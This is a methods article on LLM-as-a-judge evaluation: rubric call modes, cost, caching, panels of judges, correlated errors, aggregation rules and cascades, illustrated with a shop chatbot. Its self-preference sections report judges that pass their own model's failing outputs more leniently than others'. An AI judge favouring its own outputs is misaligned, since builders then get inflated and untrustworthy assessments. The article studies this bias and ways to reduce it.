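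| Accuracy, whole-rubric minus per-criterion | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, without the learner essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Verdicts that differ between the two modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when the whole-rubric call is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Neither mode was consistently more accurate. Across three judges and nine test sets, the whole-rubric call was more accurate in 13 comparisons, less accurate in 11, and tied in 3. Most of the differences were small. In the main test, only two remained significant after correcting for 27 comparisons, and both favored the whole-rubric call. It raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1 on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by language learners.

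The gain on ELLIPSE may have more to do with strictness than with halo. Both judges rated these essays too low in either mode, but less so when they read the whole rubric. Luna's ratings were 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 with a single call. Moving to a single call raised Luna's accuracy from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but lowered it from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

The mode still affects individual verdicts. About a quarter of Luna's verdicts changed between modes. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the same whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the outputs, about a seventh changed. They ran the two modes eight days apart, so changes to the models could explain part of the difference. If a team switches modes partway through a project, the scores from before and after may not be comparable.

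The whole-rubric verdicts weren't consistently less accurate, which suggests that halo didn't do serious damage in a single call. This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, because a judge can make the same number of errors in both modes but err in the same direction more often when it reads the whole rubric.

A failed call also loses more verdicts when it covers the whole rubric. DeepSeek lost nine verdicts from nine failed per-criterion requests, but 24 from only five failed whole-rubric requests.

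The study's two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were much cheaper than the LLM judges in either mode. Jev judged all nine test sets for about six cents. Each model was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But neither explains its verdicts, so developers have to work out from the answer itself why it failed.

### Judges that grade their own output

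If the shop's chatbot and its judge use the same model, the judge may be too generous. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) tested whether the way a judge applies the rubric affects this bias. The study used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", so the correct verdicts are known.

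They first calculated how often a judge passes a criterion that the output actually fails. The measure of bias is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1.

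Nine open models judged outputs in three ways: one criterion per call, all criteria in one call with a verdict on each, and one call that returned only the fraction of criteria met. They also compared outputs in pairs. Self-preference appeared in every format but was much stronger in pairwise comparisons. It was slightly stronger when models judged one criterion at a time than when they judged all of them together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own output.

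The two modes differ only slightly, and most of the bias on IFEval is small. With one criterion per call, only 2 of 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The bias can be much larger on other tasks. On a programming benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Separate calls therefore don't protect against self-preference, and the shop should avoid using the chatbot's own model, or a closely related one, as its judge.

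### Counting the calls

With three judges, the shop's test set takes 1,500 calls if each call covers the whole rubric and 6,000 if each criterion gets its own call. The cost rises by less than the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

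The main reason is that most of the cost is the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and a judge has to explain its verdict on every criterion in either mode. The whole-rubric calls reduced the judges' input by about two thirds but their output by only about a third.

Prompt caching narrows the cost gap further. Many providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts with the same text. Without caching, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.4 times as much as its whole-rubric calls.

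An invented example shows how much this can save the shop. Suppose the instructions, the policy, the customer's message and the chatbot's answer come to 2,000 tokens, and each criterion adds 100. The judge writes 200 tokens per criterion. Input costs $1 per million tokens, cached input costs $0.10 and output costs $6. For simplicity, the calculation ignores any caching between different answers:

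| 500 answers, three judges | Calls | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-rubric | 1,500 | $3.60 | $7.20 | $10.80 |
| Per-criterion, no caching | 6,000 | $12.60 | $7.20 | $19.80 |
| Per-criterion, with caching | 6,000 | $4.50 | $7.20 | $11.70 |

With caching, separate calls cost only 8% more than whole-rubric calls. The real difference would probably be larger, because a judge tends to write less per criterion when it grades them all at once. If the whole-rubric calls produced 30% less output, they would cost $8.64, and separate calls would cost 35% more.

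The savings depend on the order of the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch's software put the criterion before the text to be judged, so the calls for one output shared only the general instructions, and Luna paid for the text again each time. The shop should put the policy and the conversation first and the criterion last. It also has to send the first call for each answer slightly ahead of the others, so that the provider has stored the shared text when they arrive. Each of the three judge models needs its own cache.

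Separate calls can also take longer. On a single graphics processor, Farzi and Dietz's five-call method with Llama 3 8B took 5.4 times as long as the single-call method. A team that uses a commercial provider can avoid most of this delay by sending the calls in parallel.

Some criteria don't need a judge. In Anthropic's sample evaluation of a refund request, code checks that the support agent verified the customer's identity and processed the refund. The judge only assesses things like empathy and the clarity of the explanation. With three judges, each criterion the shop checks with code instead saves 1,500 calls.

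The shop can also group its criteria. Accuracy, completeness and policy compliance all require the policy and can overlap, so one call could handle them together and count each fault once. A second call could judge tone without the policy. The judge would then give its factual verdicts without having just rated the apology, and the test set would take 3,000 calls instead of 6,000.

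## The case for several judges

Using several judges can mean asking one model repeatedly or asking a panel of different models. Asking one model repeatedly averages out the randomness in its replies. A panel can also cancel some of its members' biases if those biases point in different directions.

Suppose a judge rates answers $b$ points too low on average, and its ratings of the same answer vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the shop averages $m$ calls, the expected squared error is

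$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

For a judge that is half a point too strict, with $\sigma = 0.8$, the typical error falls from 0.94 points with one call to 0.57 with nine. No number of calls can bring it below 0.5. A panel of three models that are off by −0.5, +0.1 and +0.3 points would have an average offset close to zero. But if all three were half a point too strict, the panel would be too.

Taking the majority of repeated pass/fail verdicts favors whichever verdict the judge gives most often, even if it is wrong. If the judge correctly fails the headphones answer for completeness in 60% of calls, a majority of five calls fails it 68% of the time. If the judge tends to overlook fees and fails the answer in only 30% of calls, the majority is right 16% of the time.

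Asking the same model repeatedly also does little if its scores rarely change. In the Bloom tests, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, so asking it five times would mostly have added cost. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined majority votes in what it calls homogeneous juries and found that a jury's size matters less than how much its members' errors depend on one another.

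*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model causes more disagreement between judges than the choice of prompt or scale. In its tests on sentiment and toxicity, bias fell as panels grew to five models, and adding the second judge reduced it most. Panels whose judges could also use different prompts and scales had less bias than panels of the same size whose judges all used the same prompt and scale.

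### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. As Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarizes the theorem, if every voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. For an odd number $n$ of judges who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

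$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine it is right 98.0% of the time.

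Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on an answer doesn't make the others more likely to get that answer wrong. Language models often share mistakes, so the effective number of judges is smaller than the number on the panel. These figures are therefore upper estimates rather than forecasts.

The other condition is that each judge is right more often than chance. A judge can meet it overall and still fail it on bad answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time overall.

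Majority voting makes such judges worse at catching failures. If three independent judges each catch 25% of the bad answers, a majority vote catches only 16%. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2%.

### Three small models against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made panels popular for LLM judging. At the time, most teams used GPT-4 as their only judge. The Cohere researchers replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

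The researchers tested the panel in six settings. In five of them, each judge decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the majority vote determined the panel's verdict. Three of these used answers based on a single search of Wikipedia, and two used answers from agents that could search several times. The sixth used Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot prompts. For that one, the researchers averaged the judges' scores and compared the resulting ranking of nine models with the ranking from human votes.

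The figures below are kappas with human labels, except for the last row, which gives correlations with the human ranking:

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Command R | Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | – | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.871 |
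| Bamboogle | – | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Arena Hard | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four datasets that GPT-4 judged. It also cost much less, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Those are 2024 prices, and the saving came from using small models, whereas a panel of three large models costs about three times as much as a single large judge.

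The panel did less well against its own members. It beat the best of them on only three of the six datasets, and the gaps were small on all six. Kohli writes that the study compared the panel with the average judge, but the tables list each member separately.

The prompt also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Verga and colleagues suspected it was bringing in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. When they told it not to overthink the task, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 fell to 0.509 and the panel to 0.699, below GPT-4. The experiment shows that three cheap models can replace an expensive one, but it is weak evidence that voting made the difference.

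### Ways to combine the verdicts

A majority vote gives equal weight to two mistakes, passing a bad answer and rejecting a good one. A builder who is more concerned about one of them can change the number of votes needed to reject an answer. The strictest rule rejects an answer if any judge fails it, which is the same as requiring every judge to pass it. The most lenient rule rejects an answer only if every judge fails it.

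Suppose three independent judges each pass 90% of good answers and fail 70% of bad ones. Of the shop's 500 test answers, 450 are good and 50 are bad:

| Rule | Good answers failed | Bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 45 | 15 |
| Majority of three | 13 | 11 |
| Any judge fails it | 122 | 1 |
| All judges fail it | 0 | 33 |

The strict rule nearly eliminates missed failures, but the shop's staff would have to review 122 false alarms. With five judges, the rule would fail 41% of the good answers.

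In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the strict rule on database queries written by language models. They ran each of the 492 queries on ten databases to check whether it was correct, then tried every possible panel of one to six open models. Some single judges accepted almost all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three accepted nearly all the correct queries and somewhat fewer of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. The choice of models mattered as well as the number. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so we can't tell from their results which rule is better.

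A threshold between a majority vote and a unanimous pass often works better than either. In Jain and colleagues' study, only about 58% of the valid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges, so requiring a unanimous pass would have rejected the other 42%. When four failing votes were enough to reject, the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote. That is still poor, and all 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Finding that four was the best number also required human labels.

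The rule has to cover cases where a judge returns no usable verdict, as happened with 9.7% of the verdicts in that experiment. If an answer needs eight passes out of 14, every missing verdict has the same effect as a fail. The majority vote's largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 14.8 percentage points, and it fell to 4.8 after the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts. The rule based on four failing votes was hardly affected, because a missing verdict doesn't count towards the four.

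The simplest ways to combine graded ratings are the mean and the median. If three judges rate an answer 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3 and the median is 4. The median is safer if the 1 came from a malfunction, but it discards useful information if only the third judge noticed a serious error. When judges agree, the choice hardly matters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores of three models and found no clear advantage in the median. That panel was also consistently stricter than human experts, and neither method can correct that error.

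A weighted vote gives better judges more influence. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, a weighted panel agreed with people slightly better than an equally weighted one, with a kappa of 0.55 versus 0.50. Choosing good weights normally requires human labels.

Another approach is to correct for each judge's severity before combining the scores. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a reasoning benchmark from Meta, used five judges to score 53 model configurations. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. *GIM* estimates each judge's leniency and subtracts it from that judge's scores, so a model doesn't gain when some of its scores from a strict judge are missing. After this correction, each judge alone ranked every model within three places of its rank from all five judges combined. A team that only wants a ranking may therefore gain little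 from using several judges.

### The geometric median

If each judge rates several criteria, its ratings can be treated as a point in space, with one dimension per criterion. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, propose combining these points with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

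Here $y_i$ holds the ratings from judge $i$. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, so judges further from it pull it harder, whereas every judge pulls equally on the geometric median. To find the geometric median, software starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and takes the weighted average as the new estimate. It repeats the weighting and averaging until the estimate settles.

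Suppose two judges rate the headphones answer 4 and 3 for accuracy and 3 and 4 for tone, on a scale from 0 to 5. A third judge's reply is unreadable, and the software records it as two zeros. The mean is 2.3 on both criteria, while the geometric median is 3.2, much closer to the other two judges' average of 3.5. If a bug turned each zero into −100, the mean would drop to −31, but the geometric median would stay at 3.2.

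An ordinary median for each criterion also resists this kind of failure, and gives 3 here. The geometric median has an advantage when each rating looks plausible but the combination doesn't, as when a faulty judge gives random extremes such as 0 for accuracy and 5 for tone. With a single criterion and an odd number of judges, the two methods give the same result.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open models and three sets of rated chatbot answers, replacing up to half of the judges' ratings with artificial errors. When they set 30% of the ratings to random extremes, a panel of three small models had an average error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When the faulty ratings were all zeros or mirror images of the correct ones, the two methods' errors differed by no more than about 0.3. The largest difference, an error of 9.2 instead of 4,951, came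 from faulty ratings far outside the scale, which a range check would also have caught.

The mean is slightly better than the geometric median when judges are only imprecise, because random errors in both directions cancel. Without artificial errors, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger. The geometric median also can't help when two of three judges fail together. Failure rates vary a lot. For example, unreadable replies averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model reached 33%. A builder can handle unreadable replies by asking the judge again, so the geometric median is most useful against faulty ratings that look normal.

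### Insurance against choosing a poor judge

The best practical reason to use a panel is that a builder without human labels can't tell which judge is best. A model's general reputation is a poor guide, since GPT-4 was the strongest model in Verga and colleagues' study but the weakest judge on two datasets. Among the members of the study's panel, Haiku was the best judge on some datasets and Command R on others. When Kohli tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

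The choice of judge can change a result substantially. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of three judges. Gemini marked 41.7% of the checks as passed, GPT-5.4 marked 53.6% and Claude marked 63.5%, so a team using only one of them could have reported any of these numbers. The majority vote limits the influence of the strictest and the most lenient judge, although the one in the middle isn't necessarily right.

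Suppose one of the shop's three candidate judges is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, but the shop doesn't know which is which. If it picks one at random, it can expect 76.7% accuracy and has a two-in-three chance of getting a weaker judge. If it uses all three and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 86.8% of the time. That is about three points below the best judge, but the shop avoids the risk of picking a judge that is 20 points below the best.

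Human labels would weaken this argument, because the shop could use them to estimate each judge's accuracy, $p$. For independent judges, the best weight for each vote is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the strong judge and 0.85 for each weak one. The strong judge would then outvote the other two together, so the shop could drop them and make two thirds fewer calls.

### Reducing self-preference

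A panel also limits the damage when a judge favors its own model's outputs. In a three-judge majority vote, that judge decides the result only when the other two disagree. Suppose it passes 30% of its own model's failing outputs and an unrelated judge passes 20%, a ratio of 1.5. If errors are independent, a panel that includes it passes 13.6% of those outputs and a panel of three unrelated judges passes 10.4%, a ratio of 1.3.

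Pombal and colleagues took the largest open or commercial judge from each of five model families, combined their verdicts by majority vote, and tested the panel on instructions that a program can check. The vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and it was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The improvement came more from the quality of the judges than from the variety of families. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias further.

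Adding judges can greatly reduce self-preference where the bias is strong. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), each model chose between résumés written by people and résumés it had written itself. Adding two small Llama models with little self-preference to the vote reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 30%. But the small models can outvote GPT-4o whenever they agree, and a less biased choice may still be a poor one. *CAREBench* found no strong self-preference in its individual judges, so its panel had little to remove.

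## How often judges make the same mistakes, and what a panel then adds

Most of the panel calculations so far assumed that judges err independently, but real judges often don't. If the shop's policy mentions the 10% fee only in a footnote, several judges may miss it for that reason and pass the headphones answer on completeness. If most of the panel does this, the majority vote will be wrong too.

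### The effective number of judges

Suppose $k$ judges rate the same answer. Each judge's error has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of judges:

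$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A panel is equivalent to at most $1/r$ independent judges, where $r$ is the correlation between judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 in the experiment described below, which limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of 2.6 independent judges.

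For pass/fail verdicts, the builder lists each judge's verdicts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlates the judges' lists. If two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 answers and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 10, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.375.

The formula is exact for raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. It also describes an average rather than a majority vote, so it measures how much the judges overlap but doesn't predict the panel's accuracy.

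### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

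Kohli then repeated the test on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance:

| Dataset | Correlation of errors | Effective judges | Panel | Best member | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
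| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently of the others. The real panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulated one. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number of judges on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94.

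Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs of judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

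A higher effective number doesn't always mean a more accurate panel. Removing Gemini lowered the number from 2.18 to 2.14 but raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. A judge that guesses at random would raise the effective number, because its errors are independent, but would make the verdicts worse.

### Weighting the votes differently

Kohli also tried three alternatives to a simple majority. The first, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges, without human labels. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Judges that share mistakes agree often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

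Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy changed the result by at most 0.2 points. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the largest weight was only 11% above the smallest and the weighted vote was close to an ordinary majority vote. The third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

On SNLI, giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have gained 6.5 points, nearly half of the 14-point shortfall. Better weights therefore existed, although finding them takes human labels. The results don't support Kohli's broad conclusion that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from a panel worth about 2.2 independent votes.

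Newer methods use more information than the votes alone. When several judges like an answer, their scores don't show whether they are responding to its quality or its length. *VoirDire* (2026) compares judges' scores on paired versions of an output that differ in a superficial feature, and gives less weight to combinations of judges that react to the change. It was up to 5.3 points more accurate on pass/fail and preference tasks than existing ways to combine verdicts. *CARE* (2026) instead builds a statistical model of hidden influences, such as length or formality, that affect all the judges. Kohli argues that CARE still can't separate these influences from quality using scores alone, but didn't test this.

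### How far Kohli's result carries

The comparison favored the best judge because Kohli used the same items to pick that judge and to make the comparison. With nine equally accurate judges and 1,000 items, luck alone would put the top scorer about one to two points above its true accuracy. This could explain the near-tie on MNLI and part of the gap on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, but not the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

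A panel still protects a team without labels against choosing a weak judge. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average. But Kohli's results show that a panel is a poor substitute for finding out which judge is good.

Contested labels can also make many judges look wrong on the same item. If 49 people choose one label and 47 choose another, the "correct" label is close to a coin toss, and nine judges that prefer the other will all count as wrong. This clearly happened on some of the 51 items that every judge got wrong. Of those items, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and in 22 no label got half the votes.

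But contested labels are only part of the explanation. On 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. The number was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

The largest uncertainty is whether the result applies to judging free text. On MNLI, the judge picks one of three technical labels for a pair of sentences, which is quite different from checking a support answer against a policy. Evidence from other tasks mostly supports the result but is less direct.

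Acharya and colleagues, who proposed the geometric median for panels, measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between 13 judges' scores on three sets of chatbot answers. A high correlation between scores doesn't necessarily mean that judges make the same errors, since two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1. A second measure, available for two of the sets, recorded whether each judge's ratings fell within a fixed distance of the reference. Correlations on this measure were 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones. The benefit of adding judges leveled off at three.

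*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found a similar limit. In its tests, groups of three different models had 37% less bias than a single judge on sentiment and 35% less on toxicity. Using more than three models reduced bias only slightly further.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel that was more accurate than any of its members. Its 21 judges were seven models, each run with three prompts, and they checked whether product descriptions support statements such as "the color is silver". The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Its majority verdict was right 95.0% of the time.

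However, people checked only about 14% of the labels. The others counted as correct because the panel's majority agreed with the label from the program that generated the data, so on those items the panel was right by definition and any judge that disagreed with it was wrong. An expert who audited 400 of these items overturned only 3% of the labels, but the comparison still gives the panel an advantage over its members.

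### Mistakes that cross model families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they were choosing at random among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

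Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. Replacing a panel's members with stronger models may therefore make the judges more accurate but cause their remaining errors to overlap more. For example, *SLMJury* (2026) built all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best small models, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

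Shared mistakes also distort the scores of the models under test. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The resulting scores were too high for models weaker than the judge and too low for stronger ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether LLM judges make the same mistakes as decision models, which write no text and might therefore make different ones. From each of seven test sets, they took the 12 errors that the decision model Jev made most confidently. Three LLM judges repeated these 84 errors in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%).

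Some repetition is expected, because if all the judges are too strict, they will often choose the same wrong rating. To estimate how much, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each LLM judge gave that wrong rating to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. This gave an expected repeat rate of 50.3%. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

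These were the most confident errors, and many involved disputed labels. On the six test sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But on HealthBench replies, the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 cases, and the LLM judges still repeated Jev's confident errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected. The LLM judges repeated 58% to 68% of all Jev's errors on the seven test sets, compared with an expected 27% to 54%.

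In that experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch combined the three LLM judges into a jury by taking the median rating, or the majority verdict for pass/fail criteria. The jury did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the nine test sets, though they again used the same outputs to pick that judge. On learner essays, the jury was 12.8 points worse. Adding Jev as a fourth judge never helped significantly.

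On six of the seven test sets with graded criteria, all four judges were wrong together on only 17% to 32% of the verdicts. Always picking a correct judge when there was one would therefore have given 68% to 83% accuracy, compared with 54% to 75% for the best single judges. Voting doesn't identify which judge to trust, so when one judge is right and the others make the same mistake, the majority verdict is wrong.

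### Asking the same judge again

Repeated calls to one model share even more mistakes than calls to different models. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested both kinds of ensemble on 80 chatbot conversations from CHARM-100. Taking three or five verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash raised its exact agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 points. Doing the same with GPT-5.4 nano lowered agreement by 2.0 to 4.1 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.1 to 5.4 points, but its kappa stayed close to zero.

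A majority vote of the three models matched 57.1% of the labels, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. Llama alone matched only 19.4%, so its vote was of little use. The panel's overall scores were still slightly closer to the reference than Gemini's, with a typical error of 0.200 compared with 0.213, because averaging reduced some large errors. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

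In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Sixteen votes from the same model were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the actual results.

Repeated calls to a judge can make its score very stable without making it accurate. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score every essay three times. Nine of them needed only one call to reach 0.80 on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, and the other three needed two. But even after averaging three calls, the best judge's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of English essays. On another set, its error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the humans.

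The sources of variation in the Brazilian essay scores explain why:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being stricter than others, overall or on certain topics | 17.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge giving different scores on repeated calls | 7.8% |

Averaging three calls to one judge reduces only the last of these, from 7.8% to 2.6%. Using three different judges cuts all three judge-related sources to a third, from a total of 39.8% to 13.3%. Neither method reduces a mistake that all 12 judges make about an essay, because the analysis counts it as a real difference between essays rather than as disagreement between judges.

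### Passing uncertain cases to another judge

A builder can also use a second judge only where the first is unsure. In this setup, called a cascade, a cheap judge reads every output and reports its confidence. The system keeps the confident verdicts and sends the other outputs to a stronger judge.

Both the cascade and the stronger judge working alone give the same verdicts on the outputs sent on, so any difference in accuracy comes from the ones the cheap judge keeps:

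$$\text{gain over the stronger judge} = s\,(a_{\text{cheap}} - a_{\text{strong}})$$

Here $s$ is the share of outputs that the cheap judge keeps, and both accuracies are measured on those outputs. Suppose the shop's cheap judge keeps 300 of 500 answers and is right on 285 of them. If the stronger judge would have been right on 282, the cascade judges three more answers correctly, a gain of 0.6 points across all 500. If both judges make the same mistakes on those 300, the gain is zero and the cascade only saves money.

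This is roughly what Rao and Callison-Burch found. A cascade with Jev as the first judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.0 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold on the same outputs they tested it on. When they chose it on one half of the outputs and tested it on the other, the largest gain fell to 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of nine test sets. However, on seven of the nine, a cascade designed to match the best LLM judge cost less than half as much.

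Escalation can also help a team decide which verdicts to trust. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for pairwise comparisons that lets the user set the required level of agreement with people. To estimate confidence, the judge decides the same comparison several times, each time after seeing a few examples of a different person's preferences. If its verdicts disagree, confidence is low.

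The method then uses a few hundred human-labeled comparisons to set the threshold. It starts with only the most confident verdicts and calculates a cautious upper limit on how often people would disagree with them. If people disagree with 12 of 200 verdicts, the observed rate is 6%, but the 90% upper limit is just under 9%. If the target is at most 10%, the method can lower the threshold further, stopping before the upper limit exceeds the target.

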